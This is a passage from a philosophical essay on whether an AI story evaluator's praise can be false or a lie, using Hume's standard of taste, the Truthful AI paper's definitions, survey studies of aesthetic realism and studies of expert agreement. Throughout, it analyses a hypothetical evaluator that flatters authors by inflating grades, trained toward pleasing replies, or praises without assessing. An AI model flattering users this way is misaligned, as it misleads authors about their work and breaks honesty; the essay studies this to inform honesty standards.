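Philosophers have considered a similar role for AI in ethics. Roderick Firth analysed moral statements in terms of how an "ideal observer" would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Critics objected that no human fits this description. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, reply that software could help people come closer to it. They describe an "artificial moral advisor" that would gather the relevant facts and tell people which option best fits their principles, such as which restaurant to choose if they care about animal welfare.

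Giubilini and Savulescu also answer the objection that moral judgment needs emotion. They argue that an emotion matters only for the function it performs, and that software could perform the same function better. Fear, for instance, may alert people to a bad outcome, but it also makes them overestimate how likely it is.

This answer covers only part of what a critic does. Critics use pleasure to recognize which features of a story matter and to weigh them into one grade. A system that weighed the features as good critics do wouldn't need to feel pleasure to do this. But on the dispositional theory, the critics' pleasure also makes the story good, and a system that feels nothing can't contribute to that. A forecaster can therefore be right or wrong by Hume's standard, but it doesn't help set the standard. If it joined the six critics and graded the story excellent, the joint verdict would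 stay the same.

The moral advisor differs from Firth's observer in taking its principles from the user. Its advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this." A similar aesthetic advisor would ask the user what she values in fiction and judge her story by those values. It could still criticise the story, because people's general principles can count against their own work. If she says that endings shouldn't depend on coincidence and hers does, the system can use her own principle to criticise it, which is how Hume proposed to refute a bad critic. The risk of flattery is greater if the system infers her standards from her opinion of her own stories.

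*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes using AI to help people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgments, taking kidney allocation as its test case. An aesthetic version could start from real readers' responses and predict how those readers would respond if they were more experienced, clearer-headed and impartial. This comes close to forecasting the joint verdict of Hume's true judges. A tester could check such a forecast only against an expert panel's verdict.

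### Praise sorted by truth and sincerity

A tester can compare the evaluator's reply with the critics' joint verdict and with the evaluator's own private grade, whether the evaluator is a judge or a forecaster. Suppose, as the argument against the reply does, that a verdict is true when it matches the joint verdict and false when the joint verdict rules it out.

The original reply is then both false and insincere, because it is two grades above both the ideal critics' verdict and the system's private grade. The two gaps can differ. If the system had privately graded the story good, it would have exaggerated its own view by one grade, and that view would itself have been one grade too high. Training the system to say what it thinks would remove only the exaggeration.

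The two faults can also cancel out if all six critics think the story excellent but the evaluator has underrated it. A candid reply would have been false, and the flattering one gives the user the right grade only by luck. Collins remarks that a liar or an actor may accidentally speak the truth, as this evaluator does. If it tells every author that their story is excellent, and one story in ten is, it will be right for one story in ten, and no author will know whether theirs is one of them. A tester who compared its replies only with the critics' grades would still mark this flattering reply correct.

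An evaluator that believes a merely competent story is excellent, and says so, is sincere but mistaken. Collins mentions the philosopher Timothy Williamson's rule that a person may assert only what they know. Under that rule, the evaluator should not have given the verdict, even if it had every reason to believe it.

Sincere error may be the hardest kind of flattery to detect. A system trained on authors' approval might learn to praise stories more highly than it privately rates them, or it might learn to rate them too highly. In the second case, a tester who compared the reply with the private rating would find that they matched. Hume's critic is in a similar state when friendship for the author makes the work seem better. If sycophancy is defined only by what a system does, both systems could be sycophantic, although only the first is insincere.

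When the evaluator grades the original story competent and says so, its reply is sincere and true. But a sincere and true reply can still mislead. A system might call the dialogue lively, which it believes and every critic would accept, and leave out the failed ending. Hume's standard applies most directly to a verdict on the whole work, so an evaluator can avoid being wrong by that standard if it never gives one.

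Finally, the ideal critics may disagree, leaving no joint verdict for the reply to match. Suppose three ideal critics grade a story good and three grade it excellent, while the evaluator privately grades it good but tells the author it is excellent. On Humean Absolutism, neither grade is true or false, so the reply isn't false and a candid one wouldn't have been true. The evaluator has still given the author a grade it doesn't hold. Half of the critics would have given the same grade sincerely, so the fault can be found only by comparing the reply with the evaluator's private grade.

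Hume's standard thus gives a tester something to check praise against, but insincere praise can pass the check.

### Which of these replies are lies

The traditional definition of lying depends on what the speaker believes and intends, so a lie doesn't have to be false. Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall" is a well-known test of this definition. Soldiers in the Spanish Civil War ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner believes the man is with relatives and sends the soldiers to the cemetery to make fools of them. But the comrade has moved to the cemetery, and they find him there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied. Other philosophers, including Thomas Carson, add that a lie must be false, so for them the prisoner only tried to lie.

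*Truthful AI* (2021), in which Evans and colleagues propose standards of truthfulness for AI systems, defines an AI "lie" as a falsehood that some process has actively selected for. If users reward false praise and training makes such praise more frequent, the praise is a lie in this sense, whatever the system believes.

The table applies the three definitions to the five cases, on the assumption that the evaluator wants the author to believe its reply and that its training favoured pleasing replies over accurate ones.

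| Reply | Speaker believes it false | Speaker believes it false, and it is | Falsehood selected for (*Truthful AI*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere and false | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Insincere but true | Lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Sincere but false | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
| Sincere and true | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Insincere, no joint verdict | Usually a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |

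The last row includes "usually" because of what the evaluator might know about the critics. If it thinks the story is good but not excellent, it believes its reply is false. If it knows that ideal critics are split and accepts Humean Absolutism, it believes its reply is neither true nor false. In that case it doesn't believe its reply, but it doesn't believe the reply is false either, so the traditional definition doesn't count it as lying.

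Requiring a lie to be false has an awkward result for praise. An evaluator might privately grade two stories competent but tell both authors that their stories are excellent. If critics would agree about one story but not the other, the evaluator has lied to only one author, although it treated both in the same way. A supporter of the requirement can say that the evaluator tried to lie to both. But nobody could tell whether an evaluator had lied without first settling how good the story was. And if Gracyk is right that Hume thought verdicts were neither true nor false, no verdict could be a lie on Hume's view, however insincere.

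The traditional definition is therefore better for deciding whether an evaluator is deceiving authors. It is less useful to an author who mainly wants to know how good her story is. The sincere but false reply could badly mislead her, yet it is a lie only under the definition in *Truthful AI*. A developer writing honesty rules for an evaluator would need to cover both cases.

### What a private grade assumes

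All five cases assume that the evaluator has its own assessment. This assumes less about a forecaster than about a judge, because a forecaster needs only an estimate of how good critics would grade the story. Its praise is insincere if it gives a higher grade than that estimate. Collins requires more, because he presents his rule as a condition of applying aesthetic concepts sincerely. On his view, a system that feels no pleasure could never sincerely call a story beautiful, even if it correctly predicted that every ideal critic would.

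The system may also have no single estimate of a story's quality. Suppose a tester asks for a grade ten times without mentioning an author, and the system answers "competent" six times and "good" four times. Its assessment may be "competent" with some uncertainty, or it may have no settled assessment and produce a new grade each time. Either way, "excellent" would be out of line with its assessments. But if it told the author that the story was good, the tester couldn't tell whether this was flattery or an answer it would have given anyone.

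The wording of the request can affect the grade too. A system might call a story "competent" when asked to grade like a magazine editor and "good" when asked to grade like a writing teacher, and neither answer is obviously its real opinion. Even if the request doesn't mention the author, the system may guess that the person asking wrote the story, so the grade that a tester treats as its private opinion may already reflect politeness.

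Even if a model has a stable private grade for a story, that grade may not affect what it tells the author. A human flatterer calls a story excellent while knowing that it is only competent. A language model might praise the story simply because the author asked, without assessing it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true. Collins says that many people talk about art this way, feigning pleasure or discussing works they have never experienced. An evaluator that praised work without assessing it would be more like them than like a liar.

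A tester can avoid some of these problems by claiming only that the evaluator's verdicts are inconsistent. If the evaluator tells a stranger that the story is competent but tells the author that it is excellent, its verdicts are inconsistent whatever it believes. This is good evidence of flattery unless the standard of comparison has also changed, for example from short stories in general to first attempts. However, the inconsistency doesn't show which verdict is the evaluator's real opinion, and it wouldn't appear if the evaluator flattered authors and strangers equally.

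### Verdicts of taste in *Truthful AI*

Evans and colleagues prefer a standard of truthfulness to one of honesty because it is difficult to attribute beliefs to AI systems. A truthful system avoids saying what is false, while an honest one avoids saying what it doesn't believe. Their preference makes sense for most matters of fact, because it is easier to look up the height of a mountain than to find out what a system believes about it. But to test whether a verdict on a story is truthful, the tester has to establish what ideal critics would think, which may be harder than discovering the system's own assessment.

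*Truthful AI* lists telling someone that a haircut looks good as an example of a white lie. By the paper's definition, a lie must be false, so the example assumes that a verdict of taste can be false. Evans and colleagues adopt only a minimal view of truth, and on such views "the haircut looks good" is true if and only if the haircut looks good. The sentence can then be true or false without any theory of beauty, but a minimal view doesn't help anyone decide which it is.

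*Truthful AI* proposes institutions that would evaluate AI systems before and after release. Such an institution could apply Hume's standard by showing a sample of stories to an expert panel and comparing the panel's grades with the AI's.

Evans and colleagues recommend that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. This standard suits the story better than a ban on every falsehood. A tester would have to show only that the reply was too likely to be false and that the evaluator could have known this, not that no ideal critic could call the story excellent. The private grade of "competent" is good evidence that the evaluator could have known. Sincere praise could also be negligent, if a more careful reading would have led the system to a lower grade. But the standard would excuse an insincere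 reply that was probably true.

Some later work does not address the problem of verdicts. One reply on the AI Alignment Forum, *truthfulness standards and credibility*, objects to the research programme as an inefficient use of talent. Ren and colleagues' honesty benchmark excludes subjective claims, so it doesn't test verdicts such as "this story is excellent".

*Truthful AI* also asks systems to add caveats to contested claims. For the story on which ideal critics are split between "good" and "excellent", an evaluator could say that some good readers would call it excellent and others wouldn't go that far, which is true even if neither grade is. Such replies suit a forecaster because they describe critics and don't imply that the system enjoyed the story. But the caveat has to describe the actual disagreement. Telling the original user "This is excellent, though tastes differ" would suggest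 that some of the critics thought so, when their grades ran only from "weak" to "good".

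## Surveys of whether people treat taste as a matter of truth

Most people, including an author who asks an evaluator whether her story is excellent, may use "excellent" to mean "excellent to me", or simply to applaud. If so, a truth condition based on the joint verdict of ideal critics does not capture what they mean. Experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments to learn how people think about philosophical questions, have studied whether ordinary speakers expect their verdicts to hold for everyone.

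The answer also matters to realists about beauty. Nick Zangwill and Noël Carroll argue that people who disagree about beauty behave as if one side must be right, and that the best explanation is that people take beauty to be a real property of things. Zangwill and Carroll conclude that common sense supports realism and that opponents must explain why common sense is mistaken. Philosophers who reject realism have often agreed that people behave this way. Kant, for example, accepted this but denied that beauty is a property of things.

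### Agathe and Ulrich

Cova and Pain (2012), in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?*, tested that starting point on 30 people in Paris, most of them students. Each read fifteen short scenes about Agathe and Ulrich, two friends from different cultures who travel together. In one scene they hear a nightingale, and Agathe calls its singing beautiful while Ulrich says it definitely isn't. Respondents chose one of four answers:

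1. Only one of the two friends is right.
2. Agathe and Ulrich are each right.
3. Agathe and Ulrich are each wrong.
4. The idea of being correct doesn't apply to such a dispute, and everyone is entitled to an opinion.

Only the first answer fits the view that verdicts hold for everyone. Nine scenes were about the beauty of artworks, natural things or people. Three were about facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and three were about likes and dislikes, such as whether pasta with ketchup is good. Most respondents chose the first answer for the facts. They chose it far less often for beauty, and not significantly more often than for likes and dislikes. Another 30 people gave the same pattern of answers about ugliness.

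Because people may not much care who is right about Agathe's nightingale, Cova and Pain asked 20 other participants to think of an artwork they themselves found beautiful and to imagine meeting someone who disagreed. Only two said that one side would be right.

The fourth answer is a poor test because a realist can also say that everyone is entitled to an opinion. Someone who thinks Ulrich is wrong but doesn't want to be rude might well choose it.

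Hume would have objected that the scenes contain no comparisons, since his own example compared Milton with Ogilby. Cova and Pain answer with a study by the psychologists Goodwin and Darley, who asked people whether certain statements were true, false, or just "an opinion or an attitude". For the statement that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown, 84% chose "opinion or attitude", and 96% did so for the statement that Miles Davis was a better musician than Britney Spears. Hume had predicted that people stop treating tastes as equal when one artist is this much better than the other. The result is evidence against him, but weaker evidence than it first appears, because people also call a view an opinion when they think it is true but can't prove it.

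### The cross-cultural survey

Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, repeated the last experiment with 2,392 people in 19 countries, by their count. Respondents described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting a person who "does not find this thing beautiful at all". The answer options no longer mentioned being entitled to an opinion.

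| Answer | Share of respondents | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One of you is correct while the other is not | 7% | 79% |
| Both of you are correct | 41% | 87% |
| Neither is correct, and it makes no sense to talk about correctness | 52% | 91% |

The respondents came from six regions:

- Europe: Bulgaria, France, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, Portugal, Spain, Switzerland and the UK
- the Middle East: Iran and Israel
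- Central and North America: Mexico and the USA
- South America: Brazil and Colombia
- East Asia: China, Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea
- South and Southeast Asia: India and Indonesia

"One is correct" was the least popular answer in every region, but its share ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in India and Indonesia. Europeans made up about 43% of the sample and Indians and Indonesians only about 8%, so the overall 7% is not an estimate for the world's population. Most East Asians (54%) said that both people were correct, while most South Americans (69%) said that neither was.

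The question is flawed because it doesn't separate a verdict from a report of liking. If one person finds a painting beautiful and another doesn't, both may be reporting their responses accurately, so even a realist could say that both are correct. Cova and colleagues tested this with 214 people in the United States. Some imagined saying "I think that this tower is round" and meeting someone who didn't think so. Others imagined saying "I find this painting very beautiful" and meeting someone who disagreed. About 70% said that one person was correct about the tower, compared with 13% for the painting.

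In another group of 103 people, the speaker said "This painting is beautiful" and the other person denied it. The share who said one of them was correct rose to 23%, so the wording matters. The format also undercounts people who believe there is a fact, since three in ten didn't give the expected answer even about the shape of a tower. But correcting for both problems would still leave "one is correct" well short of the near-universal view that philosophers had assumed.

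A realist might say that people need training to see that verdicts can be correct. Cova and colleagues had no measure of training in art, so they used general education as a rough substitute. They found that more educated respondents were less likely to say that one person was correct. People who had specialised in philosophy were more likely to say so, but only 17% of them did.

In a separate survey of philosophers, 41% called aesthetic value objective and 34.5% called it subjective. Among specialists in aesthetics, 26% called it subjective, compared with 46% of other philosophers. Cova and colleagues suspect that these specialists have mistaken their own view for common sense, though the specialists could reply that they have thought about the question for longer.

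### Giving people more ways to answer

In *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment*, Andow (2021) suspected that the answers offered in surveys exaggerate how firmly people reject aesthetic truth. Someone who thinks beauty differs in some way from the shape of a tower can say so only by rejecting the first answer. A similar problem had arisen in studies of colour. When researchers made people choose one answer, 47% denied that there is a fact about whether a tomato is red. When other researchers let people rate several statements, 72% agreed that there is a fact about an object's colour.

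Andow adapted the second method. His respondents, English speakers in Britain and the United States, first rated statements that let them express tolerance, for example that an object may appear differently to two people. They then rated the key statement, that whatever the people in the example think, in reality "the object is either beautiful or it is not beautiful". They also answered a question with Cova and Pain's four options, so Andow could compare the two methods on the same people.

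| Who disagrees | Respondents | Chose "one is right" | Agreed there is a fact | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people from different cultures | 142 | 1% | 17% | 69% |
| Two people from the same culture | 112 | 0% | 19% | 69% |
| John yesterday and John today | 123 | 1% | 20% | 63% |
| John before and after closing his eyes for one second | 61 | 7% | 41% | 46% |

Participants still rejected aesthetic truth in the first three cases when the method changed, but no longer almost unanimously. Many who no longer rejected it chose the midpoint of the scale rather than accepting it.

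The first three rows also count against some simple explanations of what people believe. If people thought each culture has its own standard, more of them should have seen a fact in the second case than in the first. If they thought each person has their own standard, answers to the third case should have differed from answers to the first two. Answers changed noticeably only in the last case, where the object, the light and John's eyesight all stay the same. Andow suggests that some people may tie correctness to very specific circumstances of judgment. He acknowledges that the change may instead be because the last case was about a car and the others about an unnamed "object". An earlier study of his about Van Gogh's sunflower paintings gives this second explanation some support, since 48% agreed with at least one statement implying that one side of the dispute was wrong.

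Andow then asked directly whether people can be mistaken about beauty. In one study, respondents said whether John, who judges a car beautiful in perfect viewing conditions, could be wrong, or could experience the car as beautiful "when in fact it is ugly". Between 77% and 92% answered yes to each question of this kind. Andow takes this as evidence that people think judgments of beauty can be correct or incorrect, even though they refuse to say who is right in a dispute.

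This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people gave much the same answers about whether a car was pleasing. In another of Andow's studies, people accepted on average 4.6 of six possible kinds of error about beauty and 4.8 about whether a roller-coaster was fun. Few people think that fun is the same for everyone, so such similar answers about beauty do little to show that verdicts on beauty hold for everyone. Andow says that his results offer "very little comfort for the realist".

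### Better and worse taste

People who deny that anyone is right about beauty may still think that some people have better taste than others. Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz (2022), in *De gustibus est disputandum*, asked 241 people from a representative American sample whether they had ever said or thought so, and 93% said they had. A single such thought is enough for a yes, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people consider all tastes equal.

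The 224 people who said yes then explained in their own words what they meant by good taste. About 26% described an ability to tell good things from bad ones, or a liking for things of real quality. Another 25% said that a person with good taste likes the same things as the respondent, and some of them added that they were half joking. For about 15%, good taste meant liking what most people like or what has lasted, though only four people mentioned the test of time. More people described bad taste as liking worthless things (29%) than as liking things the respondent dislikes (20%).

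Only three people (1.3%) defined good taste by agreement with experts. So Hume's standard is not what most Americans mean by good taste, and a philosopher who offers step 1 as a definition of what people mean by "good" would have to explain this. But step 1 doesn't have to be a definition. The joint verdict could settle whether a story is excellent even if nobody who uses the word thinks of critics, just as people knew when a child had a fever long before anyone could say what temperature counted as one. This defence works only if people's use of "excellent" roughly matches what good critics would say, and none of these surveys tested that.

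### What people do and what they tell researchers

Zangwill replies that questionnaires about correctness "do not reveal the deep nature of people's thoughts". People correct one another's verdicts, defer to experts and pay for criticism, and a realist can say that this behaviour shows what they really believe. Contesi, Terrone and colleagues (2024), in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, argue that the surveys even support the traditional problem of taste. On their account, philosophers always expected people to say that taste is subjective, and the puzzle was that people don't act as if it is.

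Pietroiusti, in *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism*, doubts that philosophers expected people's belief in aesthetic facts to be hidden from them. Carroll wrote that people in aesthetic disputes behave as though there were a fact to find. That doesn't imply that the belief is hidden, because people often behave as though something were true when they consciously believe it. If Pietroiusti is right, the surveys did refute something that realists had assumed, and the appeal to hidden beliefs is a retreat from that assumption, though it could still be correct.

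Anti-realists reply that none of the behaviour requires a belief in aesthetic truth, even a hidden one. When someone doesn't laugh at a pun, a friend may explain it, and then they both laugh, although neither thinks funniness is a fact. Cova and Pain say that arguments about art can work the same way, as when one person points out that a story is a parody.

People's choices are weak evidence that they treat taste as a matter of truth. A person can hang one painting instead of another because she finds it more beautiful, without believing that a visitor with the opposite preference would be wrong. She can also pay a film critic because they usually like the same films, without believing that people who disagree with them are wrong. Deference to experts is weak evidence too. Cova and colleagues point out that people accept that there are expert food critics while treating the taste of food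 as subjective.

Realists also appeal to grammar, because people say "this painting is beautiful" when they could say "I love this painting". Cova and Pain answer that people also say "this ice cream is yummy", and nobody infers that yumminess is a property of ice cream. Cova and colleagues suggest that talk of good and bad taste may be about character. People may call it bad taste to enjoy a racist joke, even a funny one, because of what the enjoyment reveals about the person.

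These answers work well for one kind of behaviour at a time, but less well when two people have read the story closely, have nothing left to point out, and still say the other is wrong. An anti-realist can say that each is now trying to change the other's attitude, but they would probably not describe it that way themselves.

Cova and colleagues argue that a realist who credits people with a hidden belief in aesthetic truth must also explain why they deny it when asked. The obvious explanation is that they want to be tolerant. Andow's results partly support this, since fewer people rejected aesthetic truth when they had other ways to be tolerant. But most of them still rejected it, so tolerance can't be the whole explanation.

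### Beauty and a well-made story

Most of the questions were about beauty, but an evaluator's user is more likely to ask whether her story or essay is good, and people may treat the two kinds of question differently. Someone could think that nobody is right about whether a sunset is beautiful and still think that a student is wrong to call an incoherent essay excellent, because an essay has a purpose and readers can see whether it serves that purpose.

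Some evidence suggests that answers depend on the word used and on how extreme the case is. Cova and colleagues cite studies in which people who might have been expected to treat disgust as subjective were ready to call a judgment true or false when the thing was highly disgusting. But most people still called Goodwin and Darley's statement about Shakespeare and Dan Brown an opinion, even though it was about writing. That statement compares two authors' whole careers and gives no standard of comparison, so it is broader than a claim such as "excellent, compared with short stories generally."

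A survey could test the invented case by giving respondents the story, the evaluator's reply and the six critics' grades, and asking whether the reply was false. Some respondents could see the word "beautiful" instead of "excellent", and others could judge praise of an essay's argument. If most respondents called the praise false for the essay but not for the story, step 1 would be a better fit for what people mean when they discuss essays than when they discuss fiction.

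In the same survey, researchers could tell half of the respondents that the evaluator had privately graded the story "competent". These respondents might object to the reply as insincere even if they refused to call it false.

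## Studies of how far human experts agree

A tester applying Hume's standard needs qualified judges who agree. Hume called finding them a question of fact. Researchers have since tested how consistent real judges are and how far they agree with each other, though more often on wine, pictures and design than on fiction.

### Wine judges who taste the same wine three times

A judge whose own verdicts are inconsistent can contribute little to a joint verdict. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested judges' consistency from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges received a flight of 30 wines and wasn't told that three of the samples came from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year.

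Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% occasionally scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold, a gap as large as the one between "competent" and "excellent" in the invented case. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If critics of fiction are similar, a panel's rating of "weak" deserves more trust than a rating of "excellent".

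*How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009) suggests that an expert should score at least 0.7 on a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Fewer than 30% of judges reached that score in Hodgson's study, and the same was true in a similar study by Gawel and Godden.

The threshold is a convention, and more judges would pass if it were lower. The conditions were also hard, and a person who has tasted two dozen wines in a row may not be calm and attentive, as Hume wanted a judge to be. A one-point change in score can move a borderline wine from one medal to the next, but that wouldn't explain a jump from bronze to gold. Consistency also doesn't prove good taste, since a judge who gave every sweet wine a gold medal would be consistent.

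Inconsistent judges also make differences of taste look larger than they are. Suppose two judges have the same taste, but each one's scores from a second tasting correlate at only 0.5 with their scores from the first. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The two judges' scores will then correlate at only about 0.5 with each other, because each judge varies at random around the same opinion. Someone who saw one set of scores from each might wrongly conclude that their tastes differ.

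Hodgson's test is harder to run on fiction, because a critic who reads a story twice will probably remember it. A tester could wait several months before asking for a second grade, but if the grade changed, the critic might have reconsidered the story in the meantime. Without a test like this, nobody can tell whether two critics who grade a story differently have different tastes or were in different moods.

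### Whether a finer palate makes a better judge

Hume praised Sancho's kinsmen for noticing flavours that other people missed. Supertasters, who have more taste buds than most people, seem to have the same advantage. But they rate some foods lower because they taste a bitterness that other people don't. The most sensitive taster may therefore be the worst judge of a dish made for ordinary palates.

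The puzzle can be solved if supertasters can learn to separate what they like from what they judge to be good. A trained supertaster might find a salad unpleasantly bitter and still recognise that the cook had made it well. Supertasters would then remain candidates for Hume's ideal critic, but their task would change. A supertaster who sets her displeasure aside and estimates how the salad tastes to others is predicting their reactions rather than judging in Hume's sense.

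The same could happen with stories. A copy-editor who notices every repeated word may enjoy fewer stories than other readers do, and her low grades may reflect her sensitivity as much as the writing.

### Does exposure reveal quality or breed liking?

Judges may agree because they have all seen the same works praised and reproduced. The same doubt applies to the test of time. The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after repeated contact with them, and Cutting (2003) argued that it helps keep famous paintings famous.

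Cutting started with 66 pictures from the collection of the Impressionist painter Gustave Caillebotte, including two by Caillebotte himself. He matched each with another picture by the same artist, in the same general style and with a similar date and subject. He and an assistant then searched the libraries of Cornell University for reproductions of all 132 pictures and found 4,232 in 980 books.

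He showed the pairs to 166 undergraduates for about eight seconds each and asked which picture they liked better. They chose the more frequently reproduced one 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Students who had taken an art history course also chose it 59% of the time. A smaller group of academics and graduate students, who recognised far more of the pictures, preferred the more reproduced one 57% of the time. Children aged six to nine showed almost no such preference (51%).

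The more famous pictures may still be better. Authors may choose good pictures to reproduce, and Hume would expect adults to notice merits that unpractised children miss. The students with some training in art history showed no stronger preference than the others, which is harder to reconcile with Hume's view, though few of them had much training.

Cutting therefore changed how often students saw each picture. At the start of 21 lectures in a psychology course, he showed a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, he showed the less reproduced picture in each of 51 pairs four times and its partner once. When 116 students later chose between the pictures in each pair, they preferred the more reproduced one only 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the earlier students judging the same pairs.

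Cutting took this as evidence that exposure alone explains the preferences. The experiment shows that a few seconds of exposure can shift people's choices, by nine percentage points on average. But it doesn't show that quality has no effect, because both could influence the same choice. His pairs also make an effect of quality hard to detect, since two Monets of similar date and subject are probably close in merit. Hume himself accepted that people may disagree about works that are nearly equal.

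In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment with a wider gap. They used paintings by the English Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais and the American Thomas Kinkade, whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". More than 100 students at the University of Leeds took part. One group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times during their classes, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated how much they liked each painting.

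Students who had seen the Kinkades before liked them less, the opposite of the mere exposure effect. Exposure didn't make students like the Millais paintings less, but accounts of the experiment differ on whether it made them like the paintings more. The university's announcement, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that it did, whereas Meskin and colleagues claim in their own summary only that liking didn't fall.

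People liked Kinkade's paintings less after repeated viewing, which fits Hume's remark that some showy writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. However, the result covers only two painters, who differ in much besides quality. The British students may also have been more likely to know Millais's name than Kinkade's. Repetition might make people tire of anything sweet and brightly lit, whether or not it is bad.

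Meskin and colleagues suggest a "rough and ready test" based on their result, in which a picture is bad if people like it less the more they see it. While planning further experiments, they considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as a source of bad art, but dropped him because they came to like his pictures. That is reasonable if the test works. But if the experiments are meant to check the test, researchers can't discard every supposedly bad picture that people come to like, because then no experiment could find a bad picture that people like more as they see it more.

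None of the main groups in these experiments were art experts, so the results are only indirect evidence about expert agreement. Experts in a field have usually studied the same works, which may explain some of their agreement. Critics who have read hundreds of short stories in a similar style could favour a new one for that reason.

### Experts who rate new work without instructions

The consensual assessment technique, which the American psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, is a standard way for psychologists who study creativity to have experts judge new work. People all make the same kind of thing, such as a collage or a poem, and experts in that field separately rate the results for creativity. The researcher doesn't define creativity for the experts or train them to agree, and asks them to compare the pieces with one another, not with the greatest works in the field.

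Under this method, a piece is creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. This closely resembles a dispositional theory, with real experts instead of ideal critics. Because the judges have no shared instructions, their agreement must come from something they already had in common. It is therefore more informative than agreement among people who followed the same marking scheme, although it might reflect only a fashion the judges absorbed in training.

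The method also suits the invented case, because it measures a story against comparable ones. But it measures creativity rather than quality, and an original story can be badly told.

### The Human Creativity Benchmark

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to judge creative work made by AI models. The 28 judges came from 13 countries and belonged to Contra, a network of independent creative professionals. All five authors also have positions at Contra.

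The work was of five kinds: advertising images, brand images, product videos, website landing pages, and desktop applications. Hopkins and colleagues divided each kind into three phases. In ideation, the designer looks for a direction, in mockup develops it, and in refinement makes small corrections to something almost finished. Four AI models responded to each of 93 prompts.

The judges saw the models' outputs in random order without knowing which model had made them. First they compared the four outputs two at a time, with no marking scheme, and explained their preferences. Then they rated each output from 1 to 5 on three scales:

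- prompt adherence, or how faithfully the output followed the request
- usability, or how well it would work in a professional context
- visual appeal, or how interesting, cohesive and polished it looked

This produced 5,940 comparisons, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments, although the released data files list only 3,174 comparisons.

Hopkins and colleagues expected judges to agree most about prompt adherence, which a person can check, and least about visual appeal. Agreement on prompt adherence was consistently higher. Judges also agreed when an output had an obvious fault, such as illegible text or a confusing layout. When outputs were technically competent, rankings depended more on taste. One judge of desktop applications described going by "personal opinion and taste of what looks the best in my eyes".

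Two advertising images show how much the judges' agreement varied. All the judges gave the first the same score for prompt adherence, and their comments on it were consistently favourable. The second received scores from 2 to 5 for usability and from 1 to 4 for visual appeal. One judge thought it looked stylish, like luxury fashion photography, and another thought it looked cheap.

The benchmark's main measure of agreement is Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges give the same ranking. The figures below give W for two kinds of work. Because five judges who ranked at random would average 0.2 rather than 0, the figures in brackets convert W into the average correlation between two judges' rankings, assuming five judges and no ties.

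| Kind of work | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 (0.18) | 0.436 (0.30) | 0.549 (0.44) |
| Landing pages | 0.484 (0.36) | 0.293 (0.12) | 0.333 (0.17) |

Agreement on advertising images rose as the work neared completion and judges paid more attention to things like typography, which went from 3% of comments in ideation to about 34% in refinement. Agreement on landing pages fell. In ideation, judges had mostly preferred one model's pages, but by refinement all four models were producing pages that worked, and judges increasingly explained their choices by personal preference. This drop is what we would expect from Hume's contrast between gross misjudgments and close calls.

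A second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, supports the same conclusion. It measured how far judges agreed about the outputs of a single model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Only four of the 60 values were above 0.5, and twelve were below zero. All four values for landing pages in the first phase were close to zero, even though judges' rankings of landing pages agreed most in that phase. A likely reason is that pages by different models varied much more in quality than pages by the same model.

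The three scales mix fact and taste more than their names suggest. Across refinements, scores for usability and visual appeal had a correlation of 0.818, so judges who found a design attractive also tended to find it usable. Hopkins and colleagues say the pattern isn't a clean division between objective and subjective criteria. Their marking guidelines may also have produced some of the agreement on the three scales.

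They go further and say that professional disagreement in creative fields reflects "genuine differences in taste, not measurement error". Hodgson's study of wine judges is a reason to doubt this. Some disagreement about the advertising image might have disappeared if the same people had looked again the next day. To find out, researchers would need to show judges the same outputs twice, which the benchmark did not do.

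Judges are likely to agree less about fiction than about advertisements. An advertisement answers a brief, and a judge can check whether the product is in the picture and the headline is legible. A user's story may have been written without a brief. It might therefore be easy to show that an evaluator overlooked a contradiction in the plot, but much harder to show that it was wrong to call a plain style beautiful.

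### Why a panel is more reliable than its members

Even when two experts agree only modestly, the average score of a larger group can be stable. A researcher can treat each judge's score as the sum of a part the judges share and a part particular to that judge. Averaging the scores keeps the shared part, while the individual parts partly cancel out.

Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges. With scores scaled to have a variance of 1, the common part has a variance of *r* and the individual part a variance of 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* judges leaves the first alone and divides the second by *k*. The panel's reliability is the share of the variance in its average score that comes from the common part:

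*reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

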